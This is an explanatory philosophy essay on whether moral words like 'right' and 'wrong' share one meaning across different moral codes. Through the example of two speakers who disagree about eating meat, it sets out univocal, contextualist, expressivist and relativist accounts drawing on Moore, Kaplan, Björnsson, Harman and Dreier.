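# Do "right" and "wrong" mean the same thing in every moral code?

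## What it means for two speakers to share the word "wrong"

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they call an act right or wrong, and what could make such a judgement true. Some of its oldest disputes are about words. A moral code is a set of moral standards that a person or community accepts and judges by. Communities have very different moral codes, yet their members all use "right" and "wrong", or words that translators render that way, and they argue with one another in those terms. Philosophers have several rival theories of what the words contribute to such arguments.

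Two imaginary speakers, Ana and Ben, follow different moral codes. Ana's code forbids killing animals for food. Ben's protects only persons, and neither speaker thinks a cow is a person. Ana says, "Eating meat is wrong." Ben says, "Eating meat is not wrong." They agree on every other fact that might bear on the matter, such as what a cow feels, how slaughterhouses work, and what people would eat instead.

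If Ana says "Eating meat is wrong" and Ben replies "Eating meat is not wrong", they seem to contradict each other, since Ben has added "not" to Ana's sentence. But adding "not" doesn't always produce a contradiction. If Ana says "I am hungry" and Ben replies "I am not hungry", both may be right. If "wrong" works somewhat like "I", then perhaps Ana has said that eating meat violates her code, Ben has said that it doesn't violate his, and they haven't contradicted each other.

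Many philosophers infer from a disagreement that the speakers share a meaning. On this reasoning, Ana and Ben must mean the same thing by "wrong" because they plainly disagree. G. E. Moore's 1912 argument from contradiction is of this kind. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference because speakers can and often do disagree while meaning different things by their words. If they are right, Ana and Ben's disagreement doesn't settle what either of them means, and the meaning of "wrong" has to be studied separately.

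### Ambiguity, context and evidence

The simplest way to talk past someone is to use an ambiguous word. Ana says she is going to the bank, meaning the river, and Ben asks her to pay in a cheque. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats the two uses of "bank" as two words that happen to look and sound alike. Hardly anyone thinks that Ana's "wrong" and Ben's "wrong" are unrelated words in this way.

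Polysemy is a closer relative. A polysemous word has several connected senses, as "in" does when someone is in a car, in trouble and in your thoughts. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) describes a psychological criterion, on which a speaker's mental dictionary has separate entries for the unrelated meanings of a form like "bank", but a single entry for all the senses of a polysemous word. A rougher sign is that forcing two senses into one phrase tends to sound like a joke, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a man who is in therapy and the Mafia.

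A general word can seem ambiguous even when it has only one meaning. "Aunt" covers both your mother's sister and your father's sister because its meaning leaves the side of the family open. "Wrong" is general in the same way, since it covers theft, cruelty and fraud without needing a sense for each. It seems unlikely that "wrong" is also general about moral codes, so that it just means "against some moral code or other". Ana's sentence would then be true if any code anywhere forbade eating meat, and Ben would only have to learn of one such code to see that he was mistaken.

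Context-dependence is different again. The word keeps one meaning, and what a speaker says with it changes with the situation. "I" is the standard case: it stands for Ana when Ana uses it and for Ben when Ben does, yet no dictionary lists a separate meaning for every speaker of English. "Tall" is a less obvious case. Björnsson, in *Contextualism in Ethics*, imagines Alexander calling seven-year-old Beth tall, clearly by comparison with other children her age. It would be odd to tell Alexander he was mistaken on the ground that Beth is short for an adult. "Good" behaves similarly. Tourists and farmers who both say "The weather is good" have different requirements in mind, and on the same day in the same place one remark can be true and the other false. (How sharply context-dependence differs from polysemy depends, as Liu notes, on how one defines the two.)

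None of this applies when people ask the same question but have different evidence. If Ben's code, like Ana's, forbade causing needless pain, but Ben believed that chickens feel nothing, the two would share a standard and disagree about whether chickens feel pain. Many real moral disputes are partly like this. For example, people who argue about what a country owes to refugees often disagree about the effects of helping them. The original disagreement between Ana and Ben is a purer and harder case because there is no such fact left to find out.

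Confusingly, the question itself can also be about what someone ought to do given the evidence. Björnsson borrows a case from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood in which you watch from above as someone makes his way through a maze. You can truly say that he ought to turn left, since that is the way out, and also that, given what he knows, he ought to turn right. You can say both without contradicting yourself because they answer different questions about what he ought to do.

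### Character, content, reference and extension

The standard vocabulary for this comes from David Kaplan's *Demonstratives*, which developed it for words like "I", "here" and "now". Kaplan separates two things that people mix up when they talk about "meaning". The content of a sentence is what a speaker says with it in a particular context, which is true or false. The character of a word or sentence is the fixed rule that determines its content in each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing.

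Suppose Ana says "I am hungry". The character of her sentence is the rule that every English speaker knows, the context supplies Ana, and the content is that Ana is hungry. When Ben says the same words, the character is the same, but the content is that Ben is hungry. The contents differ even if both of them are hungry, because there are possible situations in which Ana is hungry and Ben isn't. To express the same content as Ana, Ben has to use different words and tell her, "You are hungry."

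Two more terms finish the set. The reference of a word is what it stands for in a context: a person in the case of "I", a property in the case of "hungry". The extension is what you get when you take a content and look at how things actually are. For a predicate that is the set of things it is true of, and for a whole sentence it is a truth-value, true or false. Lunch changes the extension of "hungry" without changing which property the word stands for. So there are two steps:

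character + context → content

content + state of the world → extension

If "wrong" refers to anything, it refers to a property of acts, and its extension is the set of acts that have the property.

The question of whether Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "wrong" therefore has no single answer. They could share the word's character but not its content, as two speakers do with "I". They could also share its content and differ only in their beliefs about its extension, as two doctors may mean the same thing by "infectious" but disagree about which diseases are infectious. Agreement on a verdict doesn't show that the content is the same either. In Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, Peter and Julia both say "eating meat is wrong". Peter is a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, while Julia judges them by what a fully virtuous person would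 do. If each speaker's own standard fixes what "wrong" refers to, Peter has said that eating meat fails to maximise happiness, and Julia has said that virtuous people wouldn't do it.

Two speakers' words can also share a practical role, which Kaplan's scheme leaves out. This is the part a word plays in guiding decisions, blame and feeling. Ana and Ben each avoid what they call wrong and resent people who do it. A translator learning an unfamiliar language might well look for the word with that role and translate it as "wrong" before knowing which acts its speakers apply it to.

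A remark Kaplan makes about "I" suggests that Ana and Ben might not be able to settle the matter by reflecting on their own grasp of the word. Someone can hear "I" twice and understand it perfectly both times without knowing whether the content was the same, because she doesn't know whether the same person was speaking. As a competent speaker, she knows only that if the speaker was the same, the content was too. If "wrong" has a character of this sort, Ana could speak English perfectly and still not know whether Ben's "wrong" picks out the same property as hers.

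### Moral wrongness and the other kinds

A right turn can be the wrong turn, because "right" here means a direction and "wrong" means that the turn doesn't lead where the driver is going. In *The Meanings of "Right" and "Wrong"*, Wolfsdorf (2020) argues that English has at least five adjectives spelled "right", which he labels directional, political, geometrical, healthful and normative. Right hands, right-wing parties and right angles illustrate the first three. "Right" is also a verb, as in righting a ship or righting a wrong, and a noun that can mean a turn or an entitlement.

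The relevant sense of "right" here is the normative adjective, which Wolfsdorf ties to purposes, as he does "good". But being right doesn't come in degrees, as serving a purpose well does, so one knife can be better than another, while an answer is either the right one or it isn't. He adds that speakers strongly prefer, but aren't strictly required, to use "right" only when there is just one way to serve the purpose.

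His list has no separate entry for moral rightness. This fits Björnsson's treatment of "wrong" in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*. On Björnsson's account, calling something wrong seems to amount to saying that it violates some relevant norm, and the context determines whether that norm belongs to morality, etiquette, professional procedure or grammar. Suppose Ben's hosts have served a roast, and he says that eating meat isn't wrong, thinking only of table manners. Ana, who is talking about morality, doesn't disagree with that remark, so a theory of moral language doesn't have to explain a disagreement between them.

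So "wrong" depends on context in at least one respect. It doesn't follow that it also depends on the speaker's moral code, because the context might determine that the word concerns morality rather than etiquette, while the moral norm stays the same whoever is speaking. J. L. Mackie and Wedgwood both accept that such terms are context-dependent and still think that moral judgements all relate to the same fundamental requirements.

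Even within morality, "wrong" has several uses. An act can be wrong in one respect, such as breaking a promise, without being wrong all things considered. It can be wrong given what the agent knew, or wrong given all the facts. People who switch between these uses misunderstand each other for reasons unrelated to their moral codes. To exclude such cases, we will assume that Ana and Ben are both talking about what is morally wrong, all things considered, given the facts they agree on.

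### Whether there is one true morality

Knowing whether there is a single true morality would not settle whether "right" and "wrong" mean the same thing in every moral code. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, distinguishes two theses that go by the name of relativism. Metaphysical relativism is the thesis that there is no single, universally valid morality. Semantic relativism, in her broad sense, is the thesis that the truth-value of a moral claim depends on some further parameter, such as a moral code. Her analogy is motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot and moving relative to the Sun. It is a fact about the world that things move only relative to a frame of reference, and a fact about language that the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is moving" needs a frame before it is true or false. Metaphysical relativism is likewise about the world, so it could be true of a people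 who had no moral vocabulary.

Gilbert Harman, the best-known recent defender of moral relativism, means relativism in the metaphysical sense. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he considers what would follow if relativism were true but ordinary speakers built a commitment to one absolute morality into their moral concepts. Ana and Ben would then mean exactly the same by "wrong", even though there would be no single true morality. Ana's claim would be false, because the property she ascribes to eating meat doesn't exist. Ben's claim would be true in the thin sense that nothing is wrong, but false if he means that the one true morality permits eating meat.

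Harman finds this an implausible account of what people mean. People talked about motion before they knew it was relative, and he thinks it sensible to count their judgements as true when they were correct relative to the salient frame of reference. He would treat moral judgements the same way. As a compromise with the other side, he suggests there may be two predicates, one that no absolutist's moral judgement ever satisfies and one that such a judgement satisfies when it is correct by the absolutist's own framework. The only remaining question would then be which predicate deserves the name "true", and that is a question in the philosophy of language that relativism about the world doesn't settle.

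Stojanovic uses an analogy with time to argue that the opposite combination is also possible, with semantic relativism true and only one true morality. Many semanticists hold that "There has been life on Mars" expresses something that can be true at one time and false at another. But someone who utters the sentence today can't choose the time and has to evaluate it as of today, even if it will be true in a thousand years. Similarly, the meaning of "wrong" could leave the moral code unspecified even if only one code is ever the correct one to use. Most people who accept one kind of relativism are drawn to the other, but accepting one doesn't commit them to both.

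Metaphysical relativism is also a weaker claim than its critics sometimes suppose. It requires that some moral claims be true by one admissible code and false by another, but not that every claim, however monstrous, be true by some code. A relativist can hold that no admissible code permits genocide, because a society's acceptance of a set of norms doesn't by itself make them admissible. Stojanovic says that what such a limit would be based on is perhaps the most pressing question relativists face.

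### A test by success conditions

Björnsson thinks we should not test whether two people are judging the same matter by asking whether their judgements are true or false regardless of who makes them. On some theories of truth, to call a judgement true is just to agree with it, or to report that it meets one's own standards. A person who insisted that moral truth is the same for everybody could then merely be holding everybody to her own standards, which might be useful for bringing people's attitudes into line. Her insistence would be poor evidence that they were all judging the same thing.

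So he asks instead what each judge is trying to get right, and under what conditions she succeeds. If Arith and Metic each work out 936 times 724 and get the same answer, either both have succeeded or both have failed. Now suppose Gus and Tibus each try to determine whether there is anything tasty in a vending machine. Each is presumably trying to get right whether the machine holds something that suits his own taste. They may both answer yes when only one of them is right, or give opposite answers and both be right.

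Björnsson defines invariantism about a kind of judgement as the view that whenever two judges both judge that something is F, or both judge that it is not F, one is successful only if the other is. Variantism is the view that success conditions differ from judge to judge.

The definition compares people who give the same verdict, but Ana judges that eating meat is wrong and Ben judges that it isn't. Suppose invariantism holds for wrongness and Ana has succeeded in her judgement. Then Ben would also have succeeded if he had judged eating meat wrong. Since he can't succeed both by judging it wrong and by judging it not wrong, his actual judgement is a failure. So at most one of them has succeeded if invariantism holds, whereas both may have if variantism holds.

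Invariantism is a claim about judgements, and it is less closely tied to the meanings of words than one might expect. It can be true even if "wrong" is context-dependent, provided that every moral context supplies the same norm. It can also be false when every word involved has a fixed content. Suppose "immoral" stands for the same property whenever English speakers use it, but the word we translate as "immoral" from another language stands for a different property, because translators matched the two words by their practical role. Each language is then uniform, but speakers of the two languages are trying to get different things right. Some philosophers who take moral judgements to be commitments to act or feel, rather than ordinary beliefs, can also be invariantists if they think that everyone's commitments are subject to the same strong constraints.

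### Four accounts of Ana and Ben

Four competing accounts of "wrong" differ over which of these layers Ana and Ben share. On the univocal account, the word has one meaning for all the speakers being compared. Its defenders need to explain how one property could attach to the word across such different codes, which is a problem for metasemantics, the study of what gives a word its meaning or reference. Contextualists can draw on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's semantics for "must" and "ought", an existing theory of how context supplies standards. Expressivists distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting it, as a groan expresses pain without stating that anyone is in pain. Truth relativists accept Stojanovic's slot for a moral code but keep the code out of the claim's content, and they fill the slot with the code of the person assessing the claim.

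| Account | In one line | What is the same for Ana and Ben | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univocal | "Wrong" refers to one property, whoever is speaking. | Character, content and reference of "wrong"; success conditions | Their beliefs about which acts have the property |
| Contextualist | The content of "wrong" depends on a standard that the context of use supplies. | Character | Content and reference, whenever their contexts supply different standards |
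| Expressivist | The attitudes that moral sentences express explain their meaning. | The kind of attitude that calling an act "wrong" expresses | Their attitudes to eating meat: Ana condemns it and Ben does not |
| Truth-relativist | A moral claim has one content, whose truth depends on the moral code of whoever assesses it. | Character and content of "wrong" | The code each assesses by, and so which of the two claims is true as each assesses it |

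## The univocal view: one property for every speaker

According to Björnsson, Plato, Hume and Kant all assumed or defended invariantism about moral judgement, and so do most philosophers who now call themselves moral realists. Realists hold that some acts really are wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them. The univocal view of "wrong" fits naturally with this. On that view, Ana and Ben are like two people arguing about whether a mushroom is poisonous, and one of them is mistaken.

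### Moore's argument from contradiction

Moore's target in 1912 was the theory that people who call an act right or wrong are only reporting their own feelings about it. His argument works just as well against the theory that they are reporting their own standards:

1. Suppose that "wrong", whoever says it, means "in violation of the standard that I accept".
2. Then Ana has said that eating meat violates Ana's standard, and Ben has said that it doesn't violate Ben's.
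3. Both of those claims can be true together, so Ben hasn't contradicted Ana.
4. But Ben has contradicted Ana.
5. So "wrong" doesn't mean "in violation of the standard that I accept".

The argument depends almost entirely on step 4. Moore took it as plain fact that when two people disagree about whether an act is right, one is sometimes denying what the other asserts.

A relativist could replace the speaker's own standard with that of the speaker's community. Ana could then contradict her neighbours, but she still couldn't contradict Ben if he came from a community with a different code. Moore also objected that people can know their society approves of something and still think it wrong, as a lone vegetarian among meat-eaters might.

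Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some pairs of speakers use "wrong" for the same thing. Other pairs could still use it for different things, so the univocal view doesn't follow. The argument also leaves open whether two people can contradict each other without ascribing any property. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts, C. L. Stevenson held that moral judgements express feelings instead of reporting them, and so can conflict without being true or false. Moore at first conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon returned to his old position and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider abandoning it.

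### "Good", "yellow" and the open question

If "wrong" doesn't report a standard, what does it mean? Moore had answered this question for "good" nine years earlier in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, where he argued that nobody can define it. By a definition he meant an account of the parts of the thing a word stands for and how they fit together, such as the legs, heart and liver of a horse. He accepted that dictionaries can record how people use a word. You can explain a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one, because it is made of parts of a lioness, a goat and a snake. You can't explain yellow this way. Physicists can identify the vibrations of light that make us see it, but the vibrations aren't what we see, and people knew yellow long before they knew about the vibrations. Moore thought "good" was simple in the same way. Such a term is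 semantically basic, meaning that speakers can understand it and use it to define other terms but can't define it.

Moore's best-known reason is the open question argument. Suppose "good" meant "what we desire to desire". Then asking whether the things we desire to desire are good would only be asking whether we desire to desire them, and the answer would be obvious. But people can understand the question and seriously wonder about the answer. The same is true of "pleasant", and Moore expected it to be true of every other proposed definition.

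The argument also applies to "right" and "ought". In 1903 Moore defined what one ought to do as what will produce the most good. Bertrand Russell objected that people who say we ought to do what produces the most good don't merely mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore accepted the objection and later treated "ought" as a separate concept. A similar objection applies to defining "wrong" in terms of the speaker's code. Ana knows that her code forbids eating meat, yet she can still ask whether eating meat is wrong. If "wrong" meant "forbidden by my code", she would already know the answer.

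Philosophers still disagree about how much Moore's open question argument proves. It tests only one definition at a time, and someone who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. A more serious worry is that correct analyses can be surprising, because we often use a concept without being able to define it. Moore's defenders reply that the surprise normally wears off, and that once we accept an analysis, we see it as spelling out what we meant all along. But people who become convinced that only pleasure is good don't start to hear "pleasure is good" as an explanation of the word.

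Since the 1970s the most influential objection has been that Moore confused concepts with properties. "Water" and "H2O" express different concepts, and it took experiments to connect them, but being water and being H2O are the same property. Derek Parfit, a later non-naturalist, replied that the concept of water has a gap for science to fill, since it picks out whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, whereas the concept of goodness has no such gap. *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021) gives an example that doesn't depend on such a gap. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same plant, but a speaker who learned the words at different times of year could understand both without realising this. So a question can be open merely because people think about one thing in two ways. The univocal view requires that Ana and Ben ascribe the same property, whether or not some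 scientific description also picks it out.

### Why an indefinable word need not be a shared one

Later non-naturalists, including Parfit, Russ Shafer-Landau and Michael Huemer, kept the core of Moore's position, which is that normative concepts can't be defined in non-normative terms. One normative concept can still be defined by another on this view. Moore eventually allowed that "good" could mean "what one ought to desire" without any real harm to his view.

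If "good" can't be defined, that may seem to show that all speakers mean the same thing by it, because people can't define a word differently if they can't define it at all. Moore comes close to this thought when he imagines two philosophers, one of whom says that good is pleasure and the other that it is whatever people desire. If each is stating a definition, neither can refute the other. They are like two people who argue about what a triangle really is when one defines "triangle" as a circle and the other as a straight line. If good is instead a single indefinable property, the philosophers have something to argue about.

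But that claim depends on the word "single". Whether a word can be defined doesn't settle whether speakers mean the same thing by it. "Aunt" is easy to define, and everyone shares its meaning. "Yellow" has no definition, so if Ben had learned it from people who used it for orange things, he and Ana would have to compare samples to find the mistake. When they compare samples of wrong acts, Ana's include eating meat and Ben's don't. That could mean that one of them has misjudged a case, or that they learned different meanings for the word.

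Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, accepts that moral terms cannot be defined in non-moral language but doubts that everyone shares them. He is a realist who thinks it is wrong to torture a pig for pleasure, no matter what anyone says or wants. He is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but much less sure that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would have disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice. Perhaps one community says that an act is wrong₁ and the other denies only that it is wrong₂, and both are right because these are different concepts.

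Dogramaci thinks this helps realism. If many communities were giving incompatible answers to one question, at most one of them could be right, and we would need some special reason to think it was ours. That worry goes away if the communities have different concepts. A realist about wrongness can therefore give up the univocal view, at least for communities very distant from their own.

### Deep disagreement within one meaning

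Anyone who holds the univocal view has to explain how people could differ so much about a single property. Björnsson (2015), in *Moralisk oenighet utan metaetisk absolutism*, gives the example of libertarians and consequentialists, who apply moral words to systematically different things and give fundamentally different reasons for doing so.

People disagree about morality partly because they have different factual beliefs, as they often do when they argue about refugees. Bias also contributes, because moral judgements are bound up with emotion and self-interest. It is easier for Ben to find eating meat acceptable if he likes the taste. Moral questions may also be hard, and several realists add that people have only recently begun to study them free of religious and political dogma. Ana and Ben agree on the facts, so a realist has to explain their disagreement by bias and difficulty.

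*How to Define 'Moral Realism'* (Swinburne 2024) gives the most detailed account of how such a dispute might end. Swinburne starts from what Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call moral "fixed points", such as the claim that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. Nearly everyone is very confident of these and less confident of their other moral beliefs. People then look for a simple principle that entails most of what they believe, and use it to correct the rest. John Rawls called this procedure reflective equilibrium.

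In one of Swinburne's examples, John accepts killing in self-defence, in war, in certain kinds of retribution and in a duel over an insult, while Mary accepts all of these except the duel. She suggests that killing is wrong except to prevent the killing of a fellow citizen or as a court's punishment for such a killing. Her principle is much simpler than John's list and agrees with most of it, so it gives him a reason to stop approving of duels. But Swinburne says John will be rational to reject the principle if he is confident enough that duelling is justified.

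Swinburne is optimistic that if communities learned about one another's views and went on reasoning like this for centuries, they would nearly all end up with the same system. He accepts that if they would instead end up with several systems, "morally good" has several senses, one for each system. He thinks this unlikely because existing moral systems overlap so much.

This concession fits badly with Moore's argument. Suppose ideal reflection would lead Ana's community to protect animals and Ben's to protect only persons. Then, on Swinburne's account, Ana and Ben don't mean the same thing by "wrong". But they would sound just as contradictory today if their communities were going to converge. So either nobody can tell just by listening that Ben has contradicted Ana, and step 4 isn't the plain fact Moore took it to be, or the meaning of "wrong" doesn't depend on where centuries of reflection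 would lead.

### The straightforward argument

Many realists rely on more than the impression of contradiction. According to *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, once people start to think philosophically about their own moral practice, it becomes almost irresistible to see morality as objective. Björnsson calls the usual argument from such practice "the straightforward argument", and finds versions of it in Huemer, Shafer-Landau, David Brink and others. It goes roughly as follows:

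1. Moral talk and thought have features that are typical of subjects where invariantism clearly holds.
2. Invariantism can explain these features in the moral case just as it does elsewhere, without special assumptions.
3. Rival accounts need special assumptions to explain them.
4. So invariantism offers the more straightforward explanation.

People rarely ask "Wrong by whose code?" the way they ask "To the right from where you're standing?" They try to find out whether an act is wrong by examining the act, not themselves. They argue with people who reject their moral views, and they treat the reasons for their own view as reasons to think the other side is mistaken.

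Björnsson's *Do 'objectivist' features of moral discourse and thinking support moral objectivism?* gives a sympathetic account of why anyone should find this persuasive. People generally behave like this about objective matters and not about what is tasty or to their right, so they must have some fairly reliable way of telling the difference. They do make mistakes, as when they talked about witches and phlogiston as if they existed, but such mistakes are rare compared with the number of concepts we use. Unless we have reason to distrust the habit in the moral case, it is sensible to trust it.

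Björnsson's objections to premises 1 and 3 are fairly mild. Surveys count against premise 1, because people often deny in them that one side of a moral dispute must be incorrect. He is willing to grant the premise anyway, since how people argue during a dispute may matter more than what they say about morality on reflection. Premise 3 fails if a rival account has independent support. For instance, the practice of holding everybody to one's own standards would explain why hardly anyone is satisfied with "wrong for Ana but not for Ben".

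He mainly attacks premise 2. He asks how people normally work out whether they are talking about the same thing. Sometimes they look at what each speaker treats as decisive. If someone insists that a married man is a bachelor, we assume they are using the word oddly. Mathematicians who discover that they have been working from different axioms usually stop arguing and treat each claim as relative to its own system. At other times people look at what the speakers are keeping track of, as when two people with very different ideas about water are both dealing with the stuff in the river. Causal theories of reference build on cases like this.

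Neither method gives us much reason to treat Ana and Ben as judging the same matter. The killing of an animal for food settles the question for Ana but is irrelevant to Ben, and each of them keeps using "wrong" consistently mostly through agreement with people who share their code. If something other than our usual habit makes us treat Ana and Ben as disagreeing, the realist therefore needs a special explanation, just as the rivals do. If the usual habit is responsible, it is too crude to detect when speakers' criteria differ, so it is poor evidence that their criteria coincide.

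Realists often respond that people also have intractable disputes about plainly objective matters, such as who killed John F. Kennedy or how economic stimulus affects GDP in the long run. Björnsson replies that the parties to those disputes agree about what killing and GDP are, and differ over sources and models. Where people differ about the nature of the subject, as with free will, philosophers already suspect that they mean different things. Another possible response is that children learn "wrong" among people who largely agree, and get into the habit of treating everyone as judging the same matter before they meet any deep disagreement. But they would form this habit whether or not strangers meant the same thing, so it would again be no evidence that they do.

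Björnsson concludes that our behaviour in moral arguments doesn't support invariantism. None of this shows that invariantism is false, and he doesn't say it does. I think his objection also weakens Moore's argument, because the impression that Ben has contradicted Ana is part of the behaviour that needs explaining.

### Shared constraints and complete success conditions

A realist could try to do without this indirect evidence by saying what the shared success conditions are. Björnsson calls the difficulty of doing so a specification problem. Conditions that almost everyone accepts are easy to find, but they tend not to settle the disputed cases. Ana and Ben might agree, for instance, that an act is wrong if it fails to give appropriate weight to the interests of those involved. But Ana gives the cow's interests great weight, while Ben doesn't count the cow among those involved. Invariantism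 is true only if the shared conditions are exhaustive, because if they are only part of what a judgement must satisfy to succeed, the rest can vary from one judge to another.

The obvious ways of filling in the conditions have the same problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both aim at whatever reflective equilibrium would produce. If Ana counts her horror at a slaughterhouse as evidence and Ben dismisses such reactions as squeamishness, they are following different procedures under the same name. Or suppose an act is wrong if it is of the same kind as clear cases such as murder. Killing a cow resembles murder in some respects but not in others, and the clear cases don't determine which respects matter.

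Philosophers influenced by Kant have argued that moral judgement commits any rational person to constraints such as universality. But Ben can meet that constraint without changing his mind, since he is happy for everyone to eat meat. Saying that wrongness is a non-natural property doesn't help either. Perhaps more people would agree that wrong acts are those that violate norms that ought to be in force than would agree on any non-moral description. But we would still have to ask why Ben's "ought" should pick out the same non-natural property as Ana's.

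I think the realist's best answer is to reject the demand for a specification. If "wrong" is semantically basic, we shouldn't expect to state its success conditions in other words. We can still state them completely, though uninformatively, in the same words: the judgement that eating meat is wrong succeeds if and only if eating meat is wrong.

The realist then needs some reason to think that the condition is the same for both speakers, and here Williamson's approach is useful. He argues that we should assume normative words work like other words until someone shows that they don't. In standard semantics a predicate has an intension, a function that gives its extension in each possible world, and every predicate corresponds to a property. For "wrong" this gives:

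□∃Q □∀x (Qx ↔ x is wrong)

This means that, necessarily, there is a property Q that, necessarily, all and only wrong things have. Williamson also counts properties as identical if they necessarily belong to the same things, so there is exactly one such property. We accept that two people mean the same by "nurse" without asking them for a complete shared criterion. Ana and Ben speak the same language and agree about murder, cruelty and most broken promises, so a realist can say we should presume that they mean the same by "wrong" too. Rival theories also have specification problems. For example, a theory that identifies moral judgements by an attitude needs an account of which attitude, since a football fan can be furious about a substitution without thinking it immoral.

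This is a reasonable place to start, but the formula doesn't show that Ana and Ben mean the same thing. It contains the word "wrong" as one particular speaker uses it, so even if Ben asserted the same formula, his Q might not be Ana's. We can still presume that Ben means what Ana means, but evidence could overturn that presumption. Björnsson thinks that deep differences in what people treat as decisive are evidence against it, though not conclusive, and that realists have so far offered little to support the presumption.

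## The contextualist view: a standard supplied by the context

Ana thinks the killing of an animal settles whether an act is wrong, while Ben thinks it is irrelevant. Realists have to attribute this difference to bias or to the difficulty of the subject. Contextualists have the simpler explanation that Ana and Ben judge by different standards, and that the content of "wrong" depends on which standard the context supplies. Like "I", the word has the same character whichever of them uses it, but its content differs.

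### Wrong in relation to what?

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison class in mind. Harman thinks it also makes no sense to ask whether it is wrong for someone to do something without some agreement in mind. The agreement may be tacit. It exists when the members of a group each intend to follow certain principles, on the understanding that the others intend to as well.

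Harman applied this only to what he called inner judgements, such as the judgement that it was wrong of someone to act as he did. A speaker who makes one implies that the person had reasons to act differently, and endorses those reasons. Harman imagines a contented hit man who grew up respecting his criminal "family" and despising everyone else. The man would laugh at any moral argument against killing his next victim, a bank manager. Harman thinks saying "it is wrong of him to kill the manager" would be a misuse of language, because it would imply that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and say that his action is wrong.

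In such judgements, according to Harman, the moral "ought" has four places:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

This means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D. Speakers rarely mention C and M. Usually C is everything relevant, and M is whatever attitudes the speaker and the audience share. But a speaker can invoke attitudes he doesn't share. For example, he might tell someone that, as a Christian, she ought to turn the other cheek, and add that he himself intends to hit back.

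On this account Ana can't properly say that it was wrong of Ben to eat the roast, because Ben doesn't have the attitudes behind her code. Her general claim that eating meat is wrong isn't about any particular agent, so the 1975 thesis may not even apply to it. Harman's later versions are broader. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) he was inclined to accept that "wrong" is like "tall", and that a judgement that something is wrong is always incomplete without some set of moral demands. In a 1996 book with Judith Jarvis Thomson he offered a formula, which Stich quotes in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* For the purposes of assigning truth conditions, we should treat "It would be morally wrong of P to D" as if it began with "In relation to moral framework M". (The truth conditions of a sentence are the conditions under which it is true.)

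In a note replying to Stich, Harman discusses two speakers very like Ana and Ben. Jack says that eating meat is morally wrong, Jill says that it isn't, and Harman counts both remarks as true. This seems contradictory, because a sentence is normally true if and only if things are as it describes, so eating meat would have to be both wrong and not wrong. Harman answers that this principle doesn't hold for context-dependent sentences. Jack's remark "I am sick" can be true when Harman is well. In the same way, Ben can grant that Ana's sentence is true without concluding that eating meat is wrong.

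According to the course notes *True for you, maybe* (2005), Harman's main reason for his relativism is how much moralities differ, rather than anything about language. He thinks many moral disagreements come from basic differences in outlook, not from differences in circumstances or factual beliefs. If so, either one group has happened to find the truth, which he considers unlikely, or there is no single true morality. He proposes that we keep talking about wrongness, but relative to a moral framework, as we describe motion relative to a frame of reference.

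In this argument, the conclusion that there is no single true morality comes before any claim about meaning, so the argument gives someone who believes that there is one no reason to accept contextualism. The argument is also about how best to preserve moral talk, and people may not already talk that way, just as they didn't have frames of reference in mind when they first talked about motion. Stich makes the related complaint that his grandmother would have no idea how to assign truth conditions to a sentence, and that he doesn't know how to judge one assignment better than another until someone explains what the task is for. Harman replies that grandmothers are quite good at judging whether a remark about motion is right. They are, but that doesn't supply the semantic theory that Stich says the formula presupposes.

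### The speaker's motivations and the community's norms

James Dreier's "speaker relativism" of 1990 includes a semantic theory, which he took from Kaplan. *Value and Implicature* (Finlay 2005) quotes the central idea, that a moral word such as "good" has a fixed character, a rule that determines the word's content from the speaker's feelings and motivations in the context. Each time the word is used, its content is equivalent to that of some ordinary descriptive predicate.

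Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, gives the example of Alastair, a committed utilitarian, who says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person. The property he ascribes is being among the alternatives that maximise happiness. This property is not especially moral, and Alastair could have described it without any moral words. Only his way of picking it out is moral. Similarly, someone who says "It rained yesterday" states a fact she could also have stated by giving the date.

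Ana's "wrong", then, stands for some complicated property that every killing of an animal for food has, while Ben's stands for a property that many such killings lack. Their attitudes determine which property each of them means, but aren't part of what they say about eating meat. Dreier's theory therefore differs from the one Moore attacked in 1912, but Moore's argument still applies to it because Ana's claim and Ben's can both be true.

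The theory's main attraction is that it explains why moral judgements motivate people. If Ana calls eating meat wrong but feels no reluctance to order a steak, we may doubt that she meant it. Many philosophers think that the connection between judgement and motivation is conceptual, a view known as internalism. Dreier can explain this connection easily, because the character of "wrong" guarantees that each speaker's word picks out something the speaker disapproves of, or would disapprove of under ideal conditions. But this supports his theory only to the extent that internalism is plausible, and Worsnip says in *‘Ought’-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial* that internalism was more widely accepted when Dreier first wrote.

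Finlay objects that nothing moral remains in what the speaker asserts. On Dreier's theory, Alastair could assert the same proposition in a statistical report on happiness. Finlay and David Copp find this implausible and prefer to make the relation to a standard or an end part of what the speaker asserts.

Other contextualists take the relevant norms to be those that a larger group or community accepts, rather than an individual's own. Silk (2017), in *Metaethical Contextualism*, lists David Wong, Copp and J. David Velleman among them.

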